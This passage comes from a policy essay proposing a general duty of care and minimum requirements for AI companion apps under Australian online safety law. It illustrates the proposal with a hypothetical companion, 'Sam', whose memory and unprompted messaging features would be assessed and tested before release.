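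The general duty would cover the rest, including the example app's new features. Before letting Sam remember anything or message users first, the provider would have to assess and test both features and record its reasons. The duty should protect adults from manipulation and reinforced delusions without giving the provider a say in whom they become attached to. Australia could build most of this from its existing act, but Parliament would have to widen the protection for adults. When the duty starts, the industry codes will lapse. eSafety would then also need a way to set binding minimum requirements, because companies can ignore guidance more easily than a specific obligation.

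The combination would still have some of the faults of specific rules, since a minimum can become outdated or conflict with good care, as New York's memory limit might. The regulator should review the list every two years and let a provider depart from an item if it can show in advance that its alternative protects users at least as well. Under such an exception, the example app could keep a short-lived safety note about the girl without letting Sam remember everything she says.
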